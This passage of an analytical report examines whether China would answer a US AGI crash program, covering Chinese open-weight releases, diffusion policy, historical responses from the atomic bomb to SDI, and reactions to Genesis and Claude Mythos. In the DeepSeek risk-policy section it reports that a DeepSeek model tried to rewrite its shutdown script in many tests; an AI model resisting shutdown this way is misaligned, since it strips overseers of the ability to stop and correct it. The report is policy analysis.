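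A more aggressive explanation is that free models are meant to undercut American companies, which have to charge enough to pay for their research. Graylin says Chinese models released in early 2026 sell for about a tenth of the price of comparable US ones. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a USCC staff paper, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights bring wide adoption, adoption helps developers improve the models, and better models bring more adoption. Webster thinks the pressure on US prices might appeal to Chinese leaders who want to retaliate for chip controls.

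There is much less evidence that Beijing planned this. Graylin says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. Huang Ping was still urging Beijing to use open models this way in July 2026, which suggests it was not already the strategy. Commercial motives explain most of what companies have done, and the state has mostly encouraged or tolerated it.

After a US crash program began, Beijing could deliberately use open-weight releases as a cheap asymmetric response. But they would work better against private companies than against the program itself. OpenAI and Anthropic need customers to help pay for their next models, whereas a program funded by Congress could continue even if Chinese companies took all of its contractors' customers.

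### The 2026 debate about security

Chinese companies kept publishing stronger models in 2026 while analysts wondered when Beijing would stop them. In April, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected organizations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that China might also decide its open models were too dangerous to release once they posed similar risks. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

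Xi praised openness in a speech that month, and some observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster disagrees. He traces Xi's phrase, "open source and openness", to the 2017 AI plan, which predates today's language models. Xi's next point was about security and keeping AI controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

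Webster also doubts a common theory that the Party will close the models because dissidents might use them. Anyone trying to reach a large audience in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason to close them, but American and British testers had found Chinese models well behind in offensive hacking. Some Chinese experts also worry about misuse. Singer reports in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that groups convened by TC260, a standards body, have discussed how terrorists might misuse open-weight models.

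The first detailed Chinese rules for releasing weights came from a company, DeepSeek, which published a risk policy on December 3, 2026. The policy commits DeepSeek to open weights but requires one approval to offer a model online and another to publish its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek will remove the filters that protect its online service, because they don't come with the download, and test the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It will then compare the model with its rivals in each area.

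- A model weaker than the best existing open one can be released under ordinary procedures.
- A model that matches or beats the best open one needs extra tests, safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- A model that matches the leading closed ones also needs a documented margin of safety below the company's red lines.

Loss of control was already a concern. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of tests run without the provider's filters and 12 percent of tests run with them.

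The policy ties DeepSeek's openness to its position in the race, since its models will face the strictest review only if they catch up with the closed American models that outsiders can access. If a US crash program took the best American models off the market, that standard would stop rising, and DeepSeek would reach the strictest tier sooner. If DeepSeek then withheld a model for safety reasons, observers could easily mistake the decision for the start of a Chinese crash program.

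### Adoption inside China

Foreign downloads are weak evidence of whether Chinese factories and hospitals use AI. The latest official figures on domestic use come from Chen and Gu, who reported in August 2026 that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI and that more than 600 million people, over two-fifths of the population, used generative AI. They also put the core industries of the "intelligent economy" at more than 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan set the same figure for the AI industry in 2030, though the two categories may differ.

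The article gives no survey method for any of these numbers. In Chinese statistics, larger manufacturers are those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, so the 30 percent leaves out small workshops. The figure also doesn't distinguish between a factory that uses one camera to spot defects and one that has reorganized production around AI. Chen and Gu do give examples of serious use. The appliance maker Midea uses AI to inspect goods at production-line speed, and hospitals in two inland cities use an AI medical assistant from iFlytek to help write patient records.

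The United States has no good comparable figure. The US Census Bureau's regular survey covers businesses of every size, most of them small, and asks about recent use, so its results would differ from China's even if adoption were identical. Software developers are easier to compare. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American developers took up new open models at similar rates just after release, but that growth leveled off earlier in the United States.

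#### Will China miss its target?

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment predicted within a week of the AI+ announcement that the plan would fall short. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025), he compares AI+ to Internet+, the policy that helped spread online services in the mid-2010s. Internet+ also relied on local governments and private investors to act on a signal from the central government. China was creating an average of 238 venture funds a year at the time, and its share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

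Singer argues that this money has dried up. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and the $4.7 billion invested in the second quarter was the lowest in a decade. AI also needs more patient investors than food delivery or mobile payments did, because those technologies already worked. A hospital has to spend months or years fitting AI to its procedures, records and legal duties. Local governments can't easily make up the difference because they are deep in debt.

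No one seems to have answered Singer directly, but there are several reasons to doubt his forecast. Beijing's new national venture fund can replace some of the missing money. Free models make each project cheaper, and hospitals can adapt them on their own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere. Graylin thinks Chinese companies are already deploying "good enough" AI on a massive scale.

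The dispute also depends on what the target means. Singer treats it as a goal of deploying AI across 90 percent of large parts of the economy, but officials could come close to the policy's figure by counting phones and cars. So China could announce that it had met the target even if Singer was right that most companies hadn't changed how they work.

#### If adoption succeeds too fast

In a later article, Singer warns of the opposite danger. If AI spreads as quickly as Beijing hopes, it could eliminate jobs faster than the state can manage. He worries most about graduates of good universities, who worked for years to pass the national entrance exam and might find their field transformed by the time they graduate. Youth unemployment was already above 17 percent in 2025. The AI+ policy calls for assessments of the risk to employment, and the NDRC is rumored to be commissioning a large study.

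Singer acknowledges that AI could also create new white-collar jobs, and an aging population should offset some of the job losses by shrinking the workforce. China may be less exposed than the United States, since World Bank figures cited by Graylin put about 40 percent of Chinese workers in jobs exposed to AI, compared with more than 60 percent of Americans. The same figures suggest that today's AI would benefit China's economy less, which would make the growth Beijing wants harder to achieve.

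Fear of unemployment would be a reason not to copy a US program, since AGI would threaten far more jobs than today's systems do. If adoption merely disappointed, Singer expects Beijing to look again for economic stimulus, and a crash program for AGI would be an odd form of stimulus.

### Chosen or forced

China's leaders would have reasons to favor diffusion even with plenty of chips. They want AI to help with an aging population, a property slump and weak consumer confidence, and more compute wouldn't solve any of those problems. China was also using national campaigns to spread technology before the chip shortage. It launched Internet+ in 2015, seven years before the main US controls on AI chips. Its decision to limit imports of H200 chips also suggests that diffusion is a choice.

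The mood among politicians is more ambiguous. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes a ChinaTalk report that some delegates to the legislature's annual meeting in 2023 supported an AGI "moonshot", while most in 2024 saw AGI as remote from the country's economic needs. This shift may reflect a considered preference, or delegates may have lost interest because AGI seemed harder to achieve after Washington tightened its chip controls between the two meetings.

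Jin and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence that US pressure pushed China toward open models. They counted how often developers copied code repositories related to language models, which is usually the first step in modifying them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around export controls. Chinese research also shifted toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

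The effect is small, about one extra copy of each repository every seven weeks, and the controls may not have caused it. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so developers there had more reason than Americans to turn to open models as interest in the technology grew. Jin and colleagues also note that both governments were promoting open-source AI before the controls. Brookings attributes China's approach partly to necessity and partly to policy.

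Diffusion and open release probably have different causes. The government seems to have chosen diffusion, while companies publish weights largely because they lack chips, customers and fame. A US crash program wouldn't change most of the economic reasons for diffusion, but it could end open releases fairly quickly, because Beijing might want to protect its technology or companies might no longer need the exposure. Companies that publish weights may still be pursuing AGI. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models and says its goal is AGI.

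The clearest test of whether diffusion is a choice would be what China does with additional chips. If Huawei's output grows or Beijing lets in more Nvidia chips, a government that prefers diffusion would leave the new chips spread among cloud providers and companies serving users. A government that had favored diffusion only because it lacked compute would direct them to a few large training sites. Companies' behavior would be harder to interpret, because a lab with more chips might train bigger models for purely commercial reasons.

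China's reaction to a serious scare would also test whether it is spreading AI by choice, but so far it has had only a mild one, from Anthropic's Mythos. After Anthropic announced the model, Chinese companies went on to publish Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and Beijing announced no national AGI program. That fits a government that wants diffusion, but a secret US government program would be more frightening than a private company's model that Chinese labs could expect to match within a year or so.

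Beijing's reaction to a missed target would also help show whether diffusion is a choice. The 70 percent adoption goal is due in 2027. If adoption is well short and officials respond with more subsidies, easier loans or a later deadline, they probably care about diffusion for its own sake. If they move money and chips to frontier research instead, their commitment to diffusion was weaker than the plans suggest.

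## How Beijing answered earlier US programs

During the Cold War, China built nuclear weapons but stayed out of the race to the Moon, and its record of matching US programs since then is just as mixed. Warnings that an American crash program would provoke a Chinese one often draw on the Cold War. An essay by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis gives nuclear weapons and the space race as the clearest examples of rivals matching each other's programs, but the main US rival in both was the Soviet Union.

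A fair account of Beijing's responses has to start with US actions, because a list of Chinese programs would leave out every case in which Beijing did nothing. This section covers six large US programs or technical shocks that Chinese leaders clearly noticed, from the nuclear threats of the 1950s to the release of ChatGPT.

### The atomic bomb

In November 1950, after Chinese troops had surprised US forces in Korea, President Truman said publicly that the United States might use atomic weapons there. *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence* (Kulacki, 2016) traces the Chinese bomb to such threats. In May 1952, Premier Zhou Enlai and three generals debated a nuclear program while planning defense spending for the first five-year plan. Zhou doubted that China had the people, technology or raw materials to build a bomb. Many leaders thought China should try anyway if a study found it feasible.

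Prospectors then found uranium in southern China. In October 1954, Mao asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with nuclear weapons. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), Khrushchev told him to concentrate on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor because he wanted Mao's support in a Soviet power struggle. Party leaders approved a weapons program on January 15, 1955, a little over four years after Truman's remark.

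Chinese accounts present the decision to build the bomb as forced by American threats. In *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* ("'Two Bombs, One Satellite' and Innovation in Engineering"), the weapons scientist Du Xiangwan (2019) lists the threats that he says convinced Mao he needed a nuclear shield. The list includes a remark by President Eisenhower about using small nuclear weapons in the Far East, but Eisenhower made it in March 1955, two months after the decision. Several historians cited in *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* think the threats explain only the timing, and that Mao wanted the bomb mainly for China's standing in the world. Shen and Xia's evidence supports this view, since the Party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists with nuclear and rocket expertise after August 1946, before the Party governed China. Without the threats, China would probably still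 have sought the bomb, though perhaps years later.

Once China committed to building a nuclear bomb, it put the program ahead of every other national project, under guidelines of July 1958. The program cost about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, or roughly a tenth of China's GDP in 1957. By August 1960, the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home and China was in a famine. Many officials opposed continuing, as Zhao (2026) notes in *The Bomb is Back*, but the leadership kept going and tested a bomb on October 16, 1964. The hydrogen bomb followed 32 months later. By Du's count, the step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb took the Soviet Union 75 months and the United States 103.

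China followed the United States in building nuclear weapons but did not try to match the size of its arsenal. Mao saw little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Zhao attributes the small arsenal to poverty, though some writers have credited Mao with a special insight into how few warheads a country needs.

### Apollo and the canceled capsule

When President Kennedy announced the Moon program in May 1961, China could not respond. Its first home-designed liquid-fueled rocket had flown the year before and climbed 8 kilometers, after engineers fueled it with a bicycle pump. Even a simple satellite took years, according to *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), a history based on Chinese sources. Mao ordered one in 1958 after the Soviet Sputnik impressed him, but China did not launch it until April 1970, nine months after the first Moon landing. The scientists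 had planned a set of instruments, but a new chief designer removed them during the Cultural Revolution, and the satellite did little except broadcast the opening bars of a song about Mao.

China did plan a crewed spacecraft in those years, a two-person capsule called Shuguang, or Dawn. It resembled Gemini, the US capsule that came before Apollo, and engineers hoped to fly it in 1973. The project lost its political protection in September 1971, when Defense Minister Lin Biao died in a plane crash while fleeing the country after an alleged coup attempt. According to Spaceflight Histories, investigators detained Lin's supporters on the project for almost a year, and the project failed partly because it was a low priority. The last staff member returned to his unit in May 1972.

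Qian Xuesen, the US-trained engineer who had helped found China's missile program, tried again in 1978, seeking support for a crash program to put a person in space by 1985. Nothing seems to have come of it. China's first astronaut flew in October 2003, 34 years after Apollo 11.

### "Star Wars" and the 863 Program

In a speech on March 23, 1983, President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to stop nuclear missiles in flight. The speech is the closest historical match for the launch of an American AGI program, because SDI was public, expensive and aimed at a decisive advantage, and nobody knew whether it would work.

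China took three years to answer SDI. Kulacki and Lewis describe two camps in the upper bureaucracy. One wanted China to have its own high-technology program, while the other preferred modest projects with quick returns until the economy was stronger. The camps could not agree, so the second won by default. The space ministry was also discussing possible replies to SDI at a July 1985 symposium, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021).

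On March 3, 1986, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Chen Fangyun and Yang Jiachi, four senior scientists from China's weapons and space programs, bypassed the bureaucracy and sent a proposal to Deng Xiaoping. Deng held neither the top state nor the top Party post but had the final say. Wang Daheng had once shared an office with Deng's son-in-law, who delivered the letter. Deng replied within two days, telling Premier Zhao Ziyang to gather experts and decide without delay. The resulting program, 863, took its name from the year and month of the proposal.

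The scientists' cover letter mentioned Star Wars (SDI) and the reactions it would cause around the world, but SDI was only part of the problem they described. Liu's *863计划* ("The 863 Program," 2019) also lists Europe's Eureka research program and a ten-year Japanese technology plan. The scientists worked on weapons themselves, but they asked for less emphasis on weapons. According to RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009), they warned that decades of military work had crippled civilian science.

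#### How a reply to missile defense became a civilian program

About 200 experts spent months turning the letter into a plan. They soon split over whether to focus on military capabilities or the wider economy, and on April 6 Deng ruled that the technology should serve both, with civilian uses first. The finished outline covered seven fields:

- biotechnology
- space
- information technology
- advanced defense technology
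- automation
- energy
- new materials

Biotechnology came first on the list, which surprised China's biologists, according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). The defense work included high-powered lasers, which the Americans were also studying for SDI. Du led the laser experts for a time and recalls that critics questioned whether the work should continue.

Deng's ruling mattered most, since economic growth was his main goal, but Chinese views of SDI also pushed the program in a civilian direction. Some scientists thought that missile defense was partly a pretext and that Washington's real objective was to advance its technology and economy. On this view, a broad research program was a similar effort in response. The plan probably also became broader because it involved experts from many civilian and military departments, each with an interest in protecting their own field.

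The budget surprised the scientists too. When officials asked Wang Ganchang for a figure, he suggested 10 million yuan, according to Kulacki and Lewis. Xinmin Weekly gives his figure as 200 million a year. The government approved 10 billion yuan for a program expected to last around 15 years, and *Program 863* gives a similar total of about 11 billion over three five-year plans. The approved total was about half of the 1986 defense budget, but the average of roughly 700 million yuan a year was only 3 or 4 percent of it. At the exchange rate of the time, 10 billion yuan was worth less than $3 billion, while the United States spent about $30 billion on SDI in its first decade.

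The 863 Program kept its military connections. Zhu Guangya, who had helped build the bomb, led it. In the spring of 1987, Qian Xuesen was still telling colleagues to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare", as Feigenbaum (2003) recounts in *China's Techno-Warriors*. But the civilian emphasis lasted. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, describes priority research from 2001 to 2005 on 19 subjects in six civilian fields, including agriculture and environmental technology.

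The 863 Program also revived crewed spaceflight, but the government did not approve a crewed program until September 1992. Opponents argued that repeating what the superpowers had done decades earlier would impress nobody, and that even American and Soviet experts admitted the returns had been disappointing. Supporters again went through Deng's family. At a meeting in January 1991, an aerospace official had the same son-in-law slip a proposal to Deng's brother-in-law. Premier Li Peng reportedly said that the decision to pursue a crewed program could not be called wise, but that China had to make it.

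### Missile defense after 2002

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 and began placing interceptors in Alaska and California two years later as part of a national missile defense. Washington said it was worried about countries such as North Korea. But China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and even a few dozen interceptors might stop those that survived an American first strike.

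China responded mainly by making its missiles harder to destroy and intercept. It put long-range missiles on mobile launchers and worked on decoys. In 2014 it first tested a hypersonic glide vehicle, which maneuvers through the upper atmosphere, below the altitude at which the Alaskan interceptors work. The following year it paraded a version of its old DF-5 missile with several warheads. These measures were much cheaper than a shield over China, since an additional warhead or decoy costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it. China also copied the US program on a small scale, testing its own interceptor in January 2010.

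Du names American missile defense as one reason Chinese weapons scientists must keep modernizing the country's deterrent. It is unclear how much of the modernization it caused, because China was already replacing old missiles. Zhao mentions missile defense only in passing and emphasizes a more general motive. After crises with the United States between 1995 and 2001, Chinese leaders concluded that Washington was assertive because it thought China was weak. They looked for "assassin's mace" weapons, such as conventional missiles and ways to attack satellites, that could quickly offset American superiority.

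This asymmetric approach has changed as China has grown richer. Zhao cites US government estimates that China's nuclear arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 in 2025 and will pass 1,000 by 2030. China has also adopted practices it used to criticize, such as preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. Zhao describes this as convergence with the United States and Russia. If he is right, China chose cheap, indirect responses partly because it couldn't afford more, and it may now be more willing to copy US programs.

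### AlphaGo and ChatGPT

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. The Obama White House published three reports on AI late that year. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's best player, in a match in China that the authorities kept off live broadcasts. The State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, 16 months after Lee's defeat.

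In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee compared AlphaGo to Sputnik and the Chinese plan to Kennedy's speech about the Moon. The first comparison is better, because Kennedy gave one agency one goal and a deadline, whereas the Chinese plan was an industrial policy. The plan also built on earlier policies. The State Council had included AI in its Internet+ policy in July 2015, and four national agencies had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, before any of the White House reports. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for the government and sped up a policy that was already taking shape.

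The Chinese state reacted less to ChatGPT, even though it was a much more capable system. The Politburo mentioned AGI five months after ChatGPT's release, but little came of it, and AI+, the nearest equivalent to the 2017 plan, came 33 months after the release. Chinese technology companies were stronger by the time ChatGPT came out and began building their own chatbots within weeks, so the government had less need to act.

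### When China copied and when it didn't

| US program or shock | Delay | Who pushed for a reply | Cost and goal | Type of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threats from 1950 | 4 years to the decision, 14 to the test | Mao and senior generals | 10.7 billion yuan (1957 prices) for a working bomb | Mirroring, on a small scale |
| Apollo, from 1961 | No matching program; first crewed flight in 2003 | Space engineers and, until 1971, military patrons | Cost of the 1970s capsule unknown; two people in orbit | None |
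| SDI, 1983 | 3 years | Four scientists, through Deng's family | 10 billion yuan over about 15 years to keep up in seven fields | Broad, mostly civilian research |
| Missile defense, 2002 | About 12 years to the first glide vehicle test | The armed forces | Cost secret; warheads that get through | Mainly asymmetric |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 16 months | Scientists and ministries | No national budget published; a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by 2030 | Industrial policy, including diffusion |
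| ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 months to the first statement | No obvious champion | Small research projects and control of online speech | Muted, then diffusion |

The atomic bomb is the only clear case of Beijing mirroring a US program. Four conditions at the time might explain it: China faced a direct threat to its survival, another country had already reached the goal, China could afford the program, and the program had a champion with access to the top leader.

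#### A threat to survival

China seems to copy a US program only when the program poses a serious threat that nothing less expensive will counter. In the early 1950s, American officials openly discussed using atomic weapons against Chinese forces, and China had no way to strike back. Apollo and AlphaGo threatened only China's prestige. Missile defense threatened its ability to retaliate, and therefore perhaps its survival, but China could counter it for less than a shield of its own would cost.

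Whether an American AGI program would seem that dangerous depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI. Mateusz separates the claim that some AI could give its owner a decisive advantage over every rival from the claim that the United States could build it soon, which people often conflate. Beijing would have to take both claims seriously before it saw a threat to China's survival, and its public statements don't suggest that it does. The United States could change that by declaring that its program aimed at permanent superiority over China, which would be the closest equivalent to Truman's remark.

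Chinese leaders would then look for a cheaper counter, as they did with missile defense. They might consider stealing the finished model or sabotaging the data centers. If they decided that neither would work reliably, the case for a Chinese AGI program would be much stronger.

#### A proven goal

China started work on the bomb ten years after Hiroshima, so its leaders knew that one could be built. They didn't know whether SDI's missile defense would work, and they spread their funds across fields that would be useful either way. When Washington announced an AGI program, Beijing would again not know whether the technology could be built. By the SDI precedent, it would probably spend more on AI, chips and related research, with much of the money going to companies and universities pursuing practical uses.

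An American success would remove doubt about whether AGI can be built, which supports Gwern's prediction that China would mobilize at that point. But proof alone was not enough to make China mobilize after the Moon landing in 1969 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

#### A price China could pay

The bomb and the 863 Program each cost about 10 billion yuan. That was about a tenth of a year's GDP for the bomb but about 1 percent for 863, because the economy was far larger by 1986. Mao's government accepted terrible sacrifices for a weapon it considered essential, so what China can afford depends partly on how frightened its leaders are.

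China has the money for an AGI program but not the chips. It faced a similar shortage in 1952, when Zhou had doubts about building a bomb and China lacked both uranium and expertise. The shortage delayed the decision for about three years, but the leadership stayed interested and went ahead once it had found uranium and a foreign supplier of reactors, the Soviet Union. No foreign government can supply advanced chips in the same way now, because the countries that make them mostly cooperate with American controls. China therefore has to rely on its own chip industry, which the controls have pushed it to build up.

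#### A champion at the top

Personal access to leaders mattered a great deal in these programs. The four scientists won a decision in two days that the bureaucracy had failed to reach in three years, and the crewed program went ahead only after a senior admiral, Liu Huaqing, wrote to the leadership. The Shuguang capsule had lost its best-connected supporters when Lin Biao fell.

This is the condition AGI comes closest to meeting, because leading AI researchers already have some access to Xi. But a champion may not get the program he asks for. Deng accepted the proposal in the scientists' 1986 letter, then turned it toward the civilian economy. An AI scientist who asked Xi to answer an American AGI program might likewise get funding for robots and factory software instead.

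### How far the record can be trusted

Six cases are too few to establish four conditions, especially when all four occur together only once, and the conclusions also depend on which cases are chosen. China matched the American GPS satellites with its own BeiDou system, which began with two satellites in 2000 and covered the world by 2020. BeiDou had a proven goal and a bearable cost but answered no immediate threat to the country's survival, so such a threat may not be necessary for copying. China joined the Human Genome Project instead of copying it, and sequenced about 1 percent of the genome.

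Champions probably look more important than they were, because historians write about the letters that worked. Qian's failed appeal of 1978 is a rare exception. The story of four patriots and a wise leader also suits the Party, and Kulacki and Lewis warn that political authorities vet Chinese histories of the space program.

China might have started some of these programs anyway. It was interested in the bomb before it faced American threats, in AI before AlphaGo and in better missiles before 2002. The evidence that an American program mattered is stronger for 863, because SDI started the debate and the scientists cited it. But European and Japanese plans added to the pressure, and a government set on modernizing would surely have funded biotechnology and computing eventually.

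China was poor when it faced the first three American challenges, which is the biggest difference from today. It could not have matched Apollo or SDI, so those cases are weak evidence of whether it wanted to. Kulacki and Lewis think it had a different aim. Chinese space engineers told them that China wanted "a place for one's mat", the equivalent of a seat at the table, which a country can claim decades after the first arrivals. That attitude suits a fast follower, and it would make a crash program unnecessary as long as Beijing expected that it could still join later. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the first country to reach AGI could keep everyone else out, the decades they took over crewed spaceflight would be a poor guide to their behavior.

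The leader has also changed. Deng personally decided on the civilian turn of 1986, when he was putting growth ahead of the military. Zhao sees Xi as closer to Mao in believing that the United States is inherently driven to dominate and that only strategic weapons and political resolve can counter it. He adds that Xi decides such matters within a small circle. As late as 2019, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control apparently didn't know that China was working toward launching its nuclear missiles on warning. A decision to copy an American AGI program could be kept just as secret, so the Chinese diplomats and scholars whom foreigners meet might sincerely deny it.

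## How China replied to US moves in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, Xi's government had to respond to American tariffs, new chip controls, a federal AI science program and Claude Mythos, a model from the private US company Anthropic that alarmed Chinese security officials. The main weakness of this record as evidence is that none of the American moves was a crash program for AGI. Beijing has not yet faced a US effort that has both state backing and the ability to reach the frontier.

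### The Genesis Mission and China's science agent

On December 23, 2025, 29 days after Trump launched Genesis, China released an AI agent for scientists on its National Supercomputing Network, which connects more than 30 computing centers. A researcher types a request in ordinary language. The agent breaks it into smaller tasks, assigns computing power, runs simulations, analyzes the data and writes a report, without constant supervision. It supports nearly 100 kinds of scientific workflow in fields such as materials science and biotechnology. The network's operators say the agent does in about an hour what used to take a scientist a day. More than a thousand government agencies, companies, universities and research institutes use the network and could use the agent.

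The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a report from the South China Morning Post, presented the agent as China's way of competing with Genesis. The two projects look similar, since Genesis is also meant to run AI agents on government supercomputers. Its order gave the Department of Energy 270 days to show that the platform worked, so on this reading China had responded within a month and was already ahead.

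The dates in the same report make that unlikely. China started the network in 2023 and opened its platform in Tianjin in April 2024. An agent that can use more than 30 centers and handle almost 100 workflows would take much longer than 29 days to build, so work on it probably began before anyone in Beijing heard of Genesis. Science was also the first field on the AI+ list in August 2025. The report describes Genesis as Washington's answer to AI+, the reverse of what its headline implies. Genesis may have affected when Chinese officials announced the agent or how much they publicized it, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

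Even if the agent was a reply, it was diffusion rather than mirroring, because it is a tool for existing research, has no stated connection to AGI, and was offered to a thousand institutions. A better test is whether Beijing changed its plans after Genesis. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed less than four months later, was more cautious about giant computing clusters than AI+ had been. Officials had drafted much of the plan before Genesis, but they still had time to add a sentence or two if the American program had frightened the leadership.

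#### Chinese views of Genesis

Chinese commentators disagreed about whether Genesis was a true national mobilization. Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai judged in *National Mobilization for the AI Era* that it was, based on its scale and the strength of the policy, and classed it with Apollo and the Manhattan Project.

Li Yan took the opposite view in *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), published on the English-language website China-US Focus. Li argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded by concentrating resources on specific physics and engineering problems, in secret and in wartime. In Li's view, AI improves through constant changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and becomes valuable by spreading through many parts of society. Li therefore expected a "protracted war" for which a centralized national platform is poorly suited. Li also doubted that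 Washington could carry out the plan, because it was cutting research funds, the power grid was under strain, and agencies and companies would be reluctant to share their data.

A third writer, Zhang Zhipeng, thought the US government was too weak for the comparison with the Manhattan Project to fit. In the 1940s it seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents. Zhang (2025) wrote in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* that under Genesis the government has gone from "sovereign owner to a mere tenant" that must rent technology from companies. Zhang also counted six places where the order makes the work subject to available appropriations.

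A funded crash program would answer most of Zhang's objections but not Li's, because Li thinks centralization is a poor fit for AI whoever funds it. If Chinese officials agree with Li, they have a reason not to copy even a serious American program. They may well hear this argument, because Li's employer, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, has ties to the Ministry of State Security. However, Li and Zhang were writing in English for foreigners, whom they may have wanted to discourage. The Fudan article, which had the most alarmed tone of the three, first appeared in Chinese on the social media platform WeChat. Chinese experts may be more worried at home than they let on abroad, but three articles are too few to show it.

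### The shock of Claude Mythos

Mythos seems to have worried Beijing much more than Genesis did. Chinese authorities feared that it could exploit flaws in their software and that Washington might use it against them, according to two Reuters sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described the same private fear among officials who were publicly promoting open AI. In a September essay, the security minister named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

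Washington added to the worry in June 2026 when it barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model for general use. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable, but by July only some trusted American organizations could use Mythos. Citing the news site Semafor, TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026) reports that one reason for the order was that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. If the report is right, the first Chinese response to Mythos was asymmetric and came about two months after Anthropic announced the model.

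Other responses were defensive. Chinese security companies and elite state universities began building AI agents and training specialists to counter AI-driven attacks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). From July 10, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). In September, China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests on to Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

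Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, which sells to the government, said China needed to develop its own Mythos, and Chinese companies set out to build one. This copies the US but falls well short of matching a crash program for AGI. Several companies are working separately on a model that is good at hacking, and there is no public sign that the state has pooled their chips or put one body in charge.

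#### Talks about closing Chinese models

China came closest to mirroring the US in June and early July, when the commerce ministry met privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) to discuss keeping China's most advanced models from foreigners. The NDRC, which coordinates AI+, also attended. The proposals covered closed and open models, including some the companies had not yet released. Officials also discussed treating leaks and thefts of AI technology as national security offenses and limiting who could fund AI start-ups.

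Chinese legal experts had proposed a similar idea at a roundtable in May, with three levels of control. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or not be released to the public at all. A journal of China's highest court published a summary.

An end to open model releases would be one sign that China was matching a US crash program. The government considered secrecy seriously enough to consult its leading companies in July, but then let the releases continue. In August, Alibaba, which had taken part in the talks, published the weights of its best model.

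#### What the reaction left out

In June, Anthropic said that recent advances such as Mythos were bringing it closer to recursive self-improvement, as Chow reported, and it called for the option of a temporary global pause. If Chinese leaders believed that recursive self-improvement could give the US a permanent lead, they had good reason to speed up then. But officials' known reactions that summer were almost all about hacking and keeping Chinese technology in China.

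Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, still considered China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" two months after Anthropic announced the model. He was speaking on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), where another guest, David Edelman of MIT, pointed out that no memo or switch will mark the arrival of AGI, and that some people could argue it already exists. That complicates Gwern's prediction that China would mobilize after an American success. If US models become gradually more alarming, Beijing may respond gradually too, with no clear start to a Chinese program.

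### Beijing's reply to "Super Intelligence"

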